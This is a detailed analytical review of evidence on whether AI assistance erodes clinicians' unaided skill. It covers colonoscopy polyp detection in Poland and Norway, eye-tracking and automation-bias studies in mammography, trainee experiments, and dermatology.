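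The last two explanations predict the same figure, so the Polish data can't distinguish between them. One is that AI makes endoscopists search less carefully all the time, and the software makes up for only part of the loss. The eye-tracking experiment that the Polish team cite gives this some support, since endoscopists looked around the picture less while CADe was running. But it would mean that introducing the software lowered detection overall, whereas in the Veterans study, facilities that received CADe gained 4.9 points relative to those that did not. The Veterans facilities used a different system and started from a much higher ADR, so their result does not refute the Polish one, but it makes it more likely that part of the Polish decline had a local cause unrelated to AI.

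### How others have read the study

Some papers treat the Polish result as stronger evidence than its design allows. *AI in medicine* (2026), a review by Pierre Heudel and colleagues of the risk that doctors lose expertise, describes the study as a "multicenter randomized trial" and says that ADR "remained stable" with AI assistance. But the comparison between autumn and winter was not randomised, and ADR with AI was three percentage points below the earlier rate. The first mistake matters more, because randomisation would have dealt with most of the problems above. Aboelhassan, in *How Much Should We Depend on AI as an Oncologist?*, called the review "a wake-up call". Sánchez correctly describes the study as a non-randomised before-and-after comparison.

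The letters the journal published in December 2025 also express less doubt about the cause than one might expect. Van de Sande and colleagues, at Erasmus University Medical Center in Rotterdam, take the decline as evidence of "skill reallocation". They argue that when a tool reliably takes over part of a task, clinicians practise that part less and focus more on other parts. An endoscopist might spend less effort scanning each frame and more on exposing the whole bowel lining or judging which growths matter. They regard this as harmless as long as hospitals preserve the skills doctors need when the AI fails or misleads them.

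Their account implies that endoscopists exposed more of the lining while the software spotted polyps. They should then have found more adenomas on AI days than they had in autumn, but they found fewer. The study also did not measure how well they exposed the lining, so it does not show that their attention moved to other parts of the task.

Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov, of Sheba Medical Center in Israel, see more danger. They read the eye-tracking experiment as a sign that endoscopists wait for the software's cues and stop searching systematically. They add that endoscopists using CADe mistook normal lining for polyps more often. A third correspondent, Kyle Lam, raises the possible effect on less experienced endoscopists.

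In their reply, Budzyń and colleagues are more cautious than their correspondents. They say that new studies must first establish whether the effect "is genuine", and should pay close attention to control conditions and changes in skill over time, which are the weaknesses of their own comparison. They still think a real effect is plausible and point to aviation, where heavy use of automation has weakened pilots' manual flying. They are imprecise when they describe ADR falling "once AI was withdrawn", because the centres were still using it.

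### How far Norway contradicts Poland

Pedersen and colleagues did not rule out a loss among experienced endoscopists. Their odds ratio of 0.93 (interval 0.76 to 1.12) is not adjusted for differences between patients. At the lower end of that interval, a starting PDR-5 of 28.3% would fall to 23.1%.

The logarithms of the two odds ratios can be compared directly. The standard error of each is the width of its 95% interval on the logarithmic scale, divided by 3.92.

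- Poland: ln 0.69 = −0.371, standard error 0.132
- Norway: ln 0.93 = −0.073, standard error 0.099

The difference is −0.298, with a standard error of √(0.132² + 0.099²) = 0.165, so it is 1.8 standard errors from zero (*p* about 0.07). If AI had the same effect in both countries, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in 14. Any odds ratio between 0.76 and 0.89 lies inside both intervals. From the Polish starting rate, that would be a fall of two to five percentage points.

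The comparison is also imperfect because the Polish team measured ADR and the Norwegian team measured PDR-5. If AI use mainly causes endoscopists to miss tiny growths, ADR would fall but PDR-5 would not. The Norwegian study included patients with inflammatory bowel disease, whom the Polish team excluded, and used different software that the endoscopist had to switch on.

The experienced Norwegians had each used AI in about 180 colonoscopies, while the Polish endoscopists had averaged 39 after the run-in. If loss of skill grows with use, it should have been larger in Norway. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade once AI is withdrawn. It is equally possible that AI did not cause the Polish decline. In their *Reply to Henry and East*, the Yokohama researchers say that the deskilling studies differ too much in period, population and method to allow a definite conclusion.

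### A trial that could decide the question

Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which half the endoscopists would work first with AI and then without it, and the other half would do the reverse. But if AI has a lasting effect on endoscopists, those who start with it will carry that effect into their period without it, and only the first half of the trial will give an unbiased comparison.

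It would be safer to randomise whole centres and keep some of them free of AI until the end:

1. Every centre works without AI for several months, which gives each endoscopist a baseline.
2. Half the centres, chosen by lot, receive the software. A processor turns it on and off by date, as in Poland.
3. Researchers compare the change in unaided ADR at these centres with the change at the other centres over the same months.
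4. The centres with AI then give it up completely, and the researchers keep measuring.

The third step would test whether AI causes a loss, because a suspended screening programme or a bad winter should lower detection at both sets of centres, while deskilling should lower it only where endoscopists use AI. The fourth step would repeat the Norwegian measurement on the same people, so the trial would also show whether the Polish and Norwegian results can both be right.

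Researchers would also need to record each patient's exact age and reason for examination, how long the endoscopist inspected the bowel, and the length of each day's procedure list. The endoscopists would know whether they had AI assistance, but the pathologists who classify the polyps would not need to know.

ADR is a reasonable main outcome. Henry and East argue in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* that AI may break the link between ADR and cancer by adding tiny adenomas to the count, but this matters less if the trial compares only unaided examinations. The trial should still count serrated lesions and advanced adenomas separately, because a loss confined to the smallest growths would matter less to patients.

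The number of endoscopists matters more than the number of patients. Suppose each endoscopist does 100 unaided colonoscopies during the baseline and 100 later. With an ADR of about 28%, chance gives the change in one person's rate a standard error of 6.3 points. If true rates also drift by about four points for unrelated reasons, the observed changes will have a standard deviation of √(6.3² + 4²), or 7.5 points. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* points between the groups, each group needs

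*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 7.5² / *d*²

endoscopists. That is 25 per group for a six-point loss and 98 for a three-point loss. A trial that randomises centres would need more, since colleagues at one centre share patients and schedules.

No trial now under way fits this description. ACCEPT is large enough, with a planned 220,000 participants according to the University of Oslo's *Quality of cancer screening programmes*, but it assigns patients to AI or no AI, so the same endoscopists can work in both groups. It could still help because centres in six countries have joined at different times. If researchers have each centre's earlier records, they could check whether unaided ADR drops soon after the centre starts using AI, regardless of season. The University of Thessaly's *Colonoscopy Training With or Without Artificial Intelligence Among Endoscopy Residents*, which began in February 2026,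 randomises endoscopists, but it has only ten, all trainees, and is better suited to studying never-skilling.

A trial that kept some centres without AI would be ethically defensible. The American Gastroenterological Association's 2025 guideline made no recommendation for or against CADe because, Zhou explains, the evidence on cancer and deaths was so uncertain. Recruitment may be a bigger obstacle than ethics, because the control group has to consist of endoscopists who have not yet used AI regularly, and there are fewer of them each year.

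## Whether the skill is lost or attention lapses

Even a trial that proved AI use lowers endoscopists' unaided detection might not show why. They could have lost some of their ability to recognise an adenoma, or they could recognise one as well as ever but search less carefully. Both count as deskilling, but lost ability takes practice to rebuild, whereas endoscopists who search less carefully may only need a warning.

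### What each explanation predicts

Decay is the gradual loss of a perceptual skill through lack of practice. Over thousands of examinations, an endoscopist learns to spot slight changes in the colour or texture of the bowel lining. If software keeps marking these spots before she does, she gets less practice at finding them and may get worse at it. If her attention lapses instead, she can still recognise the spots, but she searches less because she usually has software to catch what she misses.

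| | If skill decays | If attention lapses |
|---|---|---|
| Onset | Slow, and worse the more practice AI replaces | Fast, once she trusts the software |
| Recovery after AI has gone | Gradual, through unaided practice | Quick, once she adjusts to working alone |
| Effect of a reminder to search carefully | Little | Detection rises at once |
| Lesions missed | Subtle ones, even in plain view | Ones she never looked at, including some she would easily recognise |

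The size of the missed adenomas is a poor guide to whether the Polish endoscopists lost skill or attention. They may have missed mainly small ones, which are harder to recognise but also easier to pass over in a hasty search. It would be more useful to know whether an endoscopist looked at the adenoma she missed, and researchers can already record this. *Eye movement patterns associated with colorectal adenoma detection* describes a screen-mounted tracker that logged the endoscopist's gaze every 30 milliseconds during withdrawal of the colonoscope. Such a record would show whether she looked at an adenoma without recognising it or failed to search the place where it was.

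Lapsed attention does not easily explain the Polish result, because the endoscopists could see when the software was off. In the theoretical paper *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development*, Macnamara, Berber and colleagues (2024) argue that people stop being complacent about a machine once it is gone, whereas a loss of skill persists. By that reasoning, a fall in detection on days without AI suggests that skill has decayed. Lapsed attention can explain the fall only if searching less becomes a habit that continues when the AI is off.

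### Whether three months is long enough for decay

The Polish endoscopists' experience ranged from 8 to 39 years and averaged 27.6. Budzyń and colleagues define experience in their statistical methods as years since graduation from medical school, so the endoscopists had presumably been doing colonoscopies for less time. Still, three months is less than 1% of that average.

They also lost very little practice. The number of diagnostic colonoscopies they did unaided fell by only 18%, or less if the run-in is counted. In those they did with AI, they still had to steer the camera, look behind folds and judge whatever the software marked. The suspension of screening may have reduced their practice further, but the software did not cause the suspension. It is hard to believe that skill decay explains the result, because they would have had to lose about a fifth of their detections within weeks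 while still doing nearly half of their examinations unaided.

The researchers told The Hospitalist that they had assumed experienced clinicians would be less affected. That assumption makes sense if skill fades without practice, but less sense if attention lapses, because long experience does not obviously stop clinicians from relying on AI to catch what they miss.

Macnamara and colleagues make the best case for skill decay, though they have no new data. They write that skills fade with disuse, and that those demanding a lot of thought fade more than physical routines. A person can also stop using part of a skill while still doing the job. Their example is a study by Casner and colleagues of pilots who had learned to fly by hand and then spent most of their careers with heavy automation. The pilots' instrument scanning and manual control were rusty but largely intact, but the pilots had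 become much worse at keeping track of the plane's position, remembering the next steps and dealing with instrument failures. Macnamara and colleagues expect AI to erode skills more than an autopilot does because AI takes over recognition and judgement.

Finding polyps involves both scanning and recognition, so it isn't clear which of the pilots' skills it most resembles. The pilots' scanning held up fairly well even after years of automation, which is mildly reassuring. But the comparison is of little help in judging the effect of three months of part-time use. It is more relevant to endoscopists who have used CADe in every examination for ten years, and nobody has yet measured how well they detect polyps without it.

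Macnamara and colleagues also argue that experts may not notice their skills decaying. A surgeon who stops operating knows she is out of practice, but one who operates with AI keeps seeing good results and has no reason to doubt herself. This is plausible for colonoscopy, but an endoscopist whose attention had lapsed would have no reason to doubt herself either, so a doctor's confidence in her skill cannot show whether she has lost it or become less attentive. Researchers could test the claim by asking endoscopists to estimate their unaided adenoma detection rate (ADR) before and after months of AI use, and comparing the estimates with their recorded rates.

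### Where people look when they have help

Eye-tracking experiments give more support to the explanation that attention lapses. *The influence of computer-aided polyp detection systems on reaction time* (Troya, Fitting and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment at University Hospital Würzburg in which 10 novices and 11 experienced staff watched 29 short colonoscopy videos twice, three weeks apart, once with boxes drawn by the detection software GI Genius and once without. Seventeen of the videos contained one polyp each, and the other 12 contained no polyps but at least one false detection by the software. Participants pressed a button when they saw a polyp, while eye-tracking glasses recorded where they looked.

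With the boxes, the median distance viewers' eyes travelled fell from 249 to 233 cm. In the videos without polyps, where viewers had to keep searching, it fell from 369 to 330 cm, or about 11%. Eye travel fell by 8% in the experienced group and 3% among novices, so experience did not appear to prevent the decline, though only 17 people had usable eye data.

Troya and colleagues suggest that the viewers were waiting for a box to appear. Another possible reason is that they were looking at false boxes, which appeared in every polyp-free video. Viewers spent about 44% of the time these boxes were on screen looking at them, and people move their eyes less while looking at a box, even if they are checking it conscientiously.

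Participants mistook normal lining for a polyp in a median of six videos with the boxes and four without, the only harm the team measured. They found a median of 16 of the 17 polyps either way, so the test was too easy to show whether a narrower search makes people miss more. The boxes did not make them faster either. The software marked a polyp after a median of 1.16 seconds, but participants took 2.90 seconds with its help and 2.97 without.

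*Is there a safety-net effect with computer-aided detection (CAD)?* (Du-Crow, Warren and colleagues, 2019) isolated the effect of expecting help. In the study, 52 non-experts searched artificial images resembling mammograms for clusters of tiny calcium deposits. In one condition, they searched unaided. In the other, they searched unaided first, then again with prompts on the suspicious spots. Eye tracking of 48 participants showed that they covered significantly less of the image in the first search when prompts were to follow.

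This is the clearest evidence that people search less because they expect prompts to catch what they miss. The effect appeared within a single experiment, too quickly for skill to have decayed. But the team found no significant harm. Participants found more of the clusters that the prompts marked, and about as many of the unmarked ones as they did without prompts (*p* = 0.38). They could look again once the prompts appeared, a second chance that an endoscopist who has already withdrawn past a fold does not have.

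The lapse seems to depend on how the prompts are triggered. *Suspicious minds* (Du-Crow, Astley and Hulleman, 2020), a follow-up with just over 40 non-experts, tested prompts that appeared only when the viewer clicked on a suspicious spot. Participants covered 66.0% of the image with this system and 65.1% without it (interval for the difference −1.4 to 3.1 points). Such prompts cannot help viewers who never look at the right place, so viewers have less reason to search carelessly. CADe for colonoscopy draws its boxes automatically, like the prompts in the earlier experiment.

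Radiologists reading real mammograms with AI support also looked at less of the image, and performed better, than when they read unaided. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, Gommers, Verboom and colleagues tracked the eyes of 12 breast radiologists from 10 institutions, with 4 to 32 years' experience. The radiologists read 150 examinations, half of them with cancer, both unaided and with an AI that scored suspicious regions from 1 to 100.

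| | Unaided | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (area under the curve) | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Cancers caught | 81.7% | 87.2% |
| Healthy examinations correctly cleared | 89.0% | 91.1% |
| Share of the breast looked at | 11.1% | 9.5% |
| Time spent looking at the lesion | 4.4 s | 5.4 s |
| Reading time | 29.4 s | 30.8 s |

The area under the curve is the chance that a reader rates a randomly chosen examination with cancer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen healthy one. Its rise was statistically significant, but the separate gains in cancers caught and healthy examinations cleared were not. The radiologists spent about as long on each examination but spent more of that time on the lesion. Gommers and colleagues call this a more efficient search, but they also write that the radiologists examined the images "less comprehensively" (quoted in Diagnostic Imaging, 2025).

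Looking at less of the breast is efficient when the AI has marked the right places but dangerous when it has not. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that, in the British experiment Sánchez describes, the ten screening readers also looked less often and more briefly at examinations in which the AI had missed the cancer.

None of these researchers recorded people's eye movements during ordinary unaided work after months with AI, so the shorter eye travel in Würzburg cannot by itself explain the Polish decline, although Pedersen and colleagues suggest that it could. Syfrah's listing says that a study of how CADe affects endoscopists' gaze during real colonoscopies is complete. That would be an advance on short videos, but a recording made on a day when the software is off would bear most directly on the Polish decline.

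### Whether a reminder would help

Nobody has tested a reminder on endoscopists whose detection had fallen after using AI. The nearest evidence is a trial of gaze guidance, reported in the American Gastroenterological Association's *Peripheral gaze guidance improves adenoma detection rate*. Eighteen expert and non-expert endoscopists examined patients with or without a system that tracked their gaze and guided it towards the edges of the screen. The adenoma detection rate was 53.3% with guidance and 39.2% without, although observation times were similar (8.4 and 8 minutes).

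The endoscopists could hardly have become better at recognising adenomas between one patient and the next, so the 14-point difference must come mostly from where they looked or how alert they were. This fits earlier research. *Eye tracking technology in endoscopy*, a review of 19 studies, links looking more at the edges of the screen and the bowel to higher detection. A modest change in search habits could therefore produce a fall as large as the one in Poland. Detection of advanced adenomas did not rise with the guidance or fall in Poland, so less dangerous adenomas accounted for the change in both places.

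However, guidance throughout the withdrawal is much stronger than a reminder at the start of the day. A reminder might also raise detection among endoscopists who had never used AI, so an improvement alone would not show that AI had made anyone careless. A proper test would give the same reminder to regular AI users and to endoscopists without AI, and check whether the regular users improved more.

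### Reduced effort after the help has gone

Lapsed attention can explain the Polish result only if people keep making less effort after they know the help has gone. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) found something like this outside medicine in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. They recruited 1,222 people online for three randomised experiments, two on fractions and one on reading comprehension. Half or slightly more of the participants could use a GPT-5 chatbot that already had the solutions and would give them on request. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning, and everyone answered three more questions alone. Each experiment took about 13 to 15 minutes.

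| Experiment | People analysed | Solved alone: AI group | Solved alone: control group | Skipped: AI group | Skipped: control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, with a test beforehand | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than 3 of the 12 practice problems, but the AI group could meet that minimum by asking the chatbot. Exclusions removed 43 of 163 people from the control group and only 6 of 191 from the AI group, which left more weak solvers in the AI group. In the second experiment, the team first screened everyone with an unaided test, and the gap shrank from 17 points to 6. The difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

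People do not forget fractions in a quarter of an hour, so decay cannot explain the gap. Skipping is a fair sign of reduced effort, because there was no penalty for a wrong answer. But even if the AI group would have solved every problem it skipped beyond the control group's number, skipping would explain only about half of the gap in each experiment. Some of the rest may come from missed practice, which is closer to never-skilling than to a lapse of attention. The control group had worked through the earlier problems and seen the correct answer after each mistake, while many in the AI group had asked the AI for answers.

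Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a task should take, so that working alone feels harder afterwards. An endoscopist might likewise find it more tedious to withdraw the scope slowly and carefully on a day without the software. If so, withdrawal times should be shorter on those days than they were before AI was introduced. The Polish team could not check this.

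The experiments are weak evidence about experts. The participants' pay did not depend on their answers, and skipping a question could not harm a patient. The chatbot solved the whole problem, whereas CADe marks a spot and leaves the endoscopist to search and judge. The participants lost their help unexpectedly in the middle of a task, while an endoscopist can see from the start that the software is off. Liu and colleagues also tested people immediately after the help was removed, and say they do not know whether the effect lasts for hours or days, or whether it grows with daily use. The experiments make it plausible that reduced effort carries over once help is withdrawn, but they can't show that this happens in doctors with decades of routine.

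### Whether the effect fades after removal

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect fades once CADe is removed, which would reconcile their Norwegian result with the Polish one. A fading effect would also fit lapsed attention better than lost skill, since attention should recover faster. But they measured no unaided colonoscopies during the months with CADe, so they could not tell whether unaided detection had fallen and then recovered.

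The Norwegian figures can at least be used to test for a loss that does not fade. The six experienced Norwegian endoscopists started from a PDR-5 of 28.3% and averaged 174 colonoscopies each after the AI was removed. If they had lost six percentage points, as the Poles did, their PDR-5 would have fallen to about 22.3%, assuming PDR-5 behaves like ADR.

| What happened to the six-point loss | Average fall after removal | Odds ratio |
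|---|---|---|
| It never faded | 6.0 points | 0.73 |
| It faded evenly over the whole phase | 3.0 points | 0.86 |
| It lasted for 30 colonoscopies, then vanished | 1.0 point | 0.95 |
| There was never any loss | 0 | 1.00 |
| Observed (95% interval) | 1.1 points | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |

The interval excludes only the loss that never faded, and by a small margin. The data fit a loss that faded within weeks and no loss at all equally well, and these endoscopists may never have relied on the software.

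Even if the drop in detection faded after the AI was removed, that would not prove that lapsed attention had caused it, because each unaided colonoscopy is also practice that could restore a decayed skill. How quickly detection recovered would be more informative. A return to normal within days would point to attention, while a gradual improvement over a hundred examinations would point to relearning. Pedersen and colleagues could estimate the speed of recovery by comparing each endoscopist's first 20 or 30 colonoscopies after removal with the later ones, though the estimate would be rough with only 13 endoscopists.

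If AI caused the whole Polish decline and the effect fades, the effect would have to last at least a day after AI use but disappear within weeks. The Polish endoscopists worked with AI on some days and without it on others, so a shorter effect would not have shown up. The limit of weeks comes from Norway, where there was so little trace of the effect.

The ACCEPT trial includes days with AI and days without it, so it could test whether searching less is a short-lived habit. If it is, unaided ADR should be lowest on the first day after a day with AI and should rise over a run of days without it. If the skill has decayed, or the winter patients had fewer adenomas, whether AI was used the day before should make no difference. The 648 later Polish examinations are too few for this test because, split into equal halves, they would show a statistically significant difference only if it reached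 about 6.4 percentage points. ACCEPT as a whole could detect a difference of about one percentage point if its schedule includes enough runs of days without AI.

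## Whether radiology and dermatology show the same effect

Nobody appears to have published a test of how well practising radiologists or dermatologists work unaided before and after months of using AI. Sánchez searched four databases in summer 2026 for a critical review published that October, and found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish colonoscopy study.

That search could have missed relevant studies, because a single reviewer chose them, did not aim to be exhaustive and took no data from preprints. The count also leaves out the Yokohama study, which found no decline. But papers on imaging describe the same gap. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* notes that there is no direct evidence of deskilling among sonographers, who perform ultrasound scans. *Radiology Staff Experiences With Integrating Artificial Intelligence Into Radiology Practice*,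 a case study of a Swedish hospital, leaves open whether and how far deskilling occurs in radiology. Even so, 77% of physicians in an American survey that Lenharo cites feared losing skills through over-reliance on AI.

One reason for the gap may be that cancers are rare in screening, which makes a study on the Polish model very hard to run. In MASAI, a large Swedish trial of AI in breast screening that Sánchez reviews, radiologists reading without AI found 5.0 cancers per 1,000 women. Suppose the detection rate is *p*₁ before AI and *p*₂ after. For an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, each period needs about

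*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

examinations. For the Polish fall, from 28.4% to 22.4%, that is about 820. For a proportional fall of the same size in breast screening, from 5.00 to 3.94 per 1,000, it is about 62,000. Radiology researchers therefore tend to use small test sets packed with cancers.

### Wrong advice in mammography

In the 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks, with suggestions supposedly from AI, 12 of which were wrong. Sánchez gives the share of mammograms that each group rated correctly:

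| Readers | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the most experienced readers rated between five and six of the 12 mammograms correctly, and the least experienced between two and three.

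The table compares good advice with bad advice rather than reading with AI and reading without it. Some readers would have misjudged some of the 12 mammograms even without a suggestion, so the drop overstates the harm relative to reading alone. The effect of wrong advice also may not be specific to AI. Sánchez cites another experiment in which the same wrong advice impaired physicians' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert.

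In July 2026, Adnan Taib, Yan Chen and colleagues at the University of Nottingham published an eye-tracking study of what happens when commercial software makes mistakes. Ten British breast-screening readers first worked unaided, then six weeks later used the software, which marked any region it scored at 10 or more out of 100. According to AuntMinnie, the software had correctly marked 26 cancers and missed 14 across the 60 examinations, and had put false marks on 14 of the 20 healthy ones.

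Of the 14 cancers that the software missed, a typical reader caught ten without AI and five or six with it, a fall in median sensitivity from 71% to 39%. But readers did better with AI on the 14 healthy examinations with false marks, correctly clearing 39% of them, compared with 21% without it.

Both changes would be expected if the readers had become less willing to call a finding suspicious. One healthy mammogram had three marks, which the software scored at 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers wrongly flagged it unaided, but only two did with AI, perhaps because the low scores reassured them. In *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (in Hall, 2026), Taib and colleagues instead attribute the missed cancers to "reduced search effort". Their eye-tracking data give this limited support. On the cancers that the software missed, the readers' eyes settled on 0.47 points per second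 without AI and 0.44 with it, a fall of about 6%, whereas detection fell by nearly half.

The study has other limits. Everyone read unaided first, so the order of the rounds could explain part of the change. The software was wrong about 28 of the 60 examinations, far more than a hospital would tolerate. According to Hall, the readers also had little experience of using AI. If so, they could not have lost skill through using it.

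In an editorial accompanying the study, Paola Clauser of the Medical University of Vienna warns that radiologists who are used to a good AI system may not notice when an update to the software or to the mammography machine worsens the system's performance. She recommends that each hospital regularly test its AI on a separate set of local examinations. These tests would reveal a decline in the software's performance but not in the radiologists' skill. Clauser also calls for particular care with residents and for research on how automation bias affects learning.

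In a second editorial, Nooshin Abbasi and Catherine Giess of Brigham and Women's Hospital call for studies of what changes as radiologists gain experience with these tools. The Nottingham team could adapt its design to do this by adding a comparison group who had not used the software and a third round, without AI, after the other readers had used it in their clinics for several months.

### How following prompts could turn into lost skill

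The Nottingham readers had not lost their skill. Six weeks earlier, working unaided, they had found many of the cancers they missed with AI.

But radiologists could lose skill even if automation bias never does visible harm. A radiologist whose software is almost never wrong will seldom follow a bad prompt, but may still get out of practice. Better software should therefore reduce the harm from automation bias, but it doesn't protect against deskilling and could make it worse by giving radiologists less reason to search for themselves.

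*AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, argues that each act of delegation to AI may be reasonable and even efficient, but that repeated delegation erodes the skill. *Ontological deskilling* describes the mechanism in the existing literature as a loss of chances to repeat a task, be corrected and consolidate what one has learned.

In breast screening, this might happen as follows. A radiologist sees that the software has marked nothing, glances over the mammogram and clears it without practising a full search. If she missed a cancer, she may not find out until the woman develops symptoms or returns for her next screening, if at all. After several thousand such readings, she may have become worse at finding cancers that nobody has marked. The Nottingham results support the first step, in which a missing mark makes a reader more likely to clear a cancer, but nobody has shown that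 the later steps follow.

*AI as Teammate* also calls deskilling the most visible of the harms it considers, because tests reveal that someone can no longer do what they once could. But the loss is visible only if someone tests them without AI. A screening service that runs AI on every mammogram has no AI-free days like those in Poland, so its radiologists' skills could decline for years without anyone noticing.

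### Novices who lost the AI halfway through

Some researchers have withdrawn AI from people reading scans, but those people were beginners. *Tool and Trainer?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports two randomised experiments with 576 medical trainees at a large teaching hospital in China. The trainees heard a one-hour lecture on lung disease, attended a 25-minute workshop on ten real cases and then judged whether the growth in each of 30 chest CT scans was benign or malignant. Surgery had confirmed the malignant cases, and three years without significant change had confirmed the benign ones. The AI classified 25 of the 30 correctly.

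In the first experiment, 336 trainees had AI in the workshop, in the test, in both or in neither.

| AI in the workshop | AI in the test | Scans judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 67.8% |
| Yes | No | 71.0% |
| No | Yes | 75.5% |
| Yes | Yes | 81.3% |

Trainees who had AI only in the workshop did 3.2 percentage points better unaided than those who never had it (interval 0.2 to 6.3). Trainees who had AI only in the test were more accurate overall than those who never had it, because they raised fewer false alarms, but they caught fewer of the cancers (about 71%, compared with 79%).

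The second experiment comes closer to testing what happens when AI is withdrawn. One group of trainees had AI for the first 15 scans and then lost it. They judged 87.7% of the remaining 15 correctly, against 77.8% for trainees who had worked alone throughout. The difference of 9.9 percentage points (interval 6.0 to 13.8) is about one and a half more scans out of 15. The group that lost AI also caught more of the cancers than those who had worked alone. A third group, whose AI in the workshop showed only the growth and its probability of being malignant, scored 82.4%.

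These are large randomised experiments with a proper unaided test, and they count against the idea that working with AI generally stops beginners from learning. But the comparison favoured the AI group, who had mostly correct answers to study for their first 15 scans while the others apparently practised without feedback. Hospitals that train residents would want to know whether AI teaches them as well as a radiologist does. *Artificial intelligence in radiology education* describes a trial that made this comparison in breast ultrasound, with 12 residents in three groups. Those who trained with AI scored 52 on average, those taught by an expert 54, and those who studied alone 38. Twelve people are too few to show that AI teaches as well as an expert.

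Liu and colleagues found that people did worse at fractions after losing their chatbot, but He and colleagues found the opposite. They think the difference lies in what the AI leaves people to do. A chatbot can give people a finished answer to copy, while a trainee with a marked CT scan can still see the scan and has to reach a diagnosis. They also offered a cash prize to the top 3%, which gave trainees a reason to think. CADe is more like the marked scan than the chatbot.

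The trainees were also much better at resisting wrong advice than the radiologists in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. In the second experiment, they disagreed with the AI in 75.6% of cases when it was wrong and in only 13.8% when it was right. He and colleagues had told them that the AI made mistakes, whereas Dratsch and colleagues had tried to build trust in it. The trainees also had only two answers to choose from, so rejecting a wrong answer always left the right one.

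These studies provide little evidence about deskilling. The trainees had almost no skill to lose, and they lost the AI partway through a single exercise, before any skill could have faded. The residents whom Savardi and colleagues studied never read without AI afterwards. No one has yet measured whether radiologists who have read scans for 20 years lose skill after using AI for two.

### Skin cancer

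*Human-AI interaction in skin cancer diagnosis* (Krakowski, Kim and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 12 studies that compared clinicians' diagnosis of skin cancer with and without AI, and pooled the results of 10.

| Clinicians | Cancers caught, alone | Cancers caught, with AI | Benign lesions cleared, alone | Benign lesions cleared, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 74.8% | 81.1% | 81.5% | 86.1% |
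| Dermatologists | 81.8% | 86.5% | 79.2% | 87.2% |
| Residents and interns | 77.8% | 85.4% | 80.1% | 87.6% |
| Other clinicians and students | 66.3% | 79.3% | 70.1% | 80.9% |

Every group did better with AI, and those with the least training in dermatology gained most. But in nine of the 12 studies, the same person diagnosed the same case first without AI and then with it, so these comparisons could not show whether using AI harmed later unaided work.

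Two Korean trials in the review come closer because they assigned patients, rather than doctors, to an examination with or without AI. The same trainees therefore presumably did both kinds, much as the Polish endoscopists did. However, neither trial measured the trainees' performance before they first used AI, so there is no baseline to compare their unaided examinations with.

The largest study in the review, by Philipp Tschandl and colleagues, may contain unused evidence. Its 302 participants diagnosed batches of 28 images, first alone and then with AI support, and could complete up to five batches. Anyone who did several batches therefore gave unaided answers after using AI. Comparing these with their unaided answers from the first batch would be an easy way to check for lost skill, although it would cover a few sessions rather than months of work.

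In the final experiment by Tschandl and colleagues, people learned to use clues derived from the AI and became better at diagnosis without it, according to Medical Xpress' *Study illustrates huge potential of human, artificial intelligence collaboration in medicine* (2020). *Human and artificial intelligence make a great team*, the team's own account, traces one clue to pigmented actinic keratoses, rough patches caused by sunlight, which the AI recognised much better than human experts did. The team suspected that people concentrate on the patch and overlook sun damage in the surrounding skin, which the AI takes into account. Teaching people this is useful, but it is ordinary teaching with a fact that researchers obtained from AI, so it does not show what happens to dermatologists who work with AI every day.

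Research on dermatologists using AI with real patients is scarce. In *Prospective Evidence on Artificial Intelligence−Assisted Melanoma Diagnostics*, Laiouar-Pedari, Kühn and colleagues (2026) searched for studies up to July 2025 and found 11 that had collected data prospectively from patients with suspected melanoma. Only one, in which 22 dermatologists assessed 228 lesions, reported how many melanomas dermatologists caught with AI and how many harmless lesions they cleared. A second tested 11 dermatologists with AI but gave only a summary measure of accuracy. None of this research covers what dermatologists can do after months of using AI.

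Interviews suggest which clinicians might be at risk. Partridge, Gillespie and colleagues (*Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers*, 2025) interviewed 30 clinicians, most of them in Australia and New Zealand. Seven were melanographers, technicians who photograph patients' skin and refer suspicious lesions to a dermatologist. All seven had used AI, and they averaged under five years' experience, compared with 14 for the dermatologists. Melanographers said they relied on AI most when they were new to the job, and there was concern about losing skills.

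The experienced clinicians mostly made up their own minds before using AI to check. One dermatologist complained that software for tracking changes in moles "circles so many things" that the team turned it off. Many of those interviewed thought that AI could help beginners most, but that beginners were also least able to spot its mistakes. These accounts show what clinicians believe about their own habits, but they don't measure skill. Partridge and colleagues also recruited largely through their own professional contacts.

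Dermatologists also say they treat the AI's two possible answers differently. *Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology* cites a survey in which 76% said they would be more likely to biopsy a seemingly harmless lesion if AI called it malignant, while 73% said they would be no less likely to biopsy a suspicious lesion if AI called it benign. The Nottingham readers did nearly the opposite, missing cancers that the software had left unmarked and dismissing many of its false marks. This may be because a dermatologist is already looking at a worrying lesion, while a radiologist may see nothing suspicious. Dermatologists may also follow AI more in practice than they say they would.

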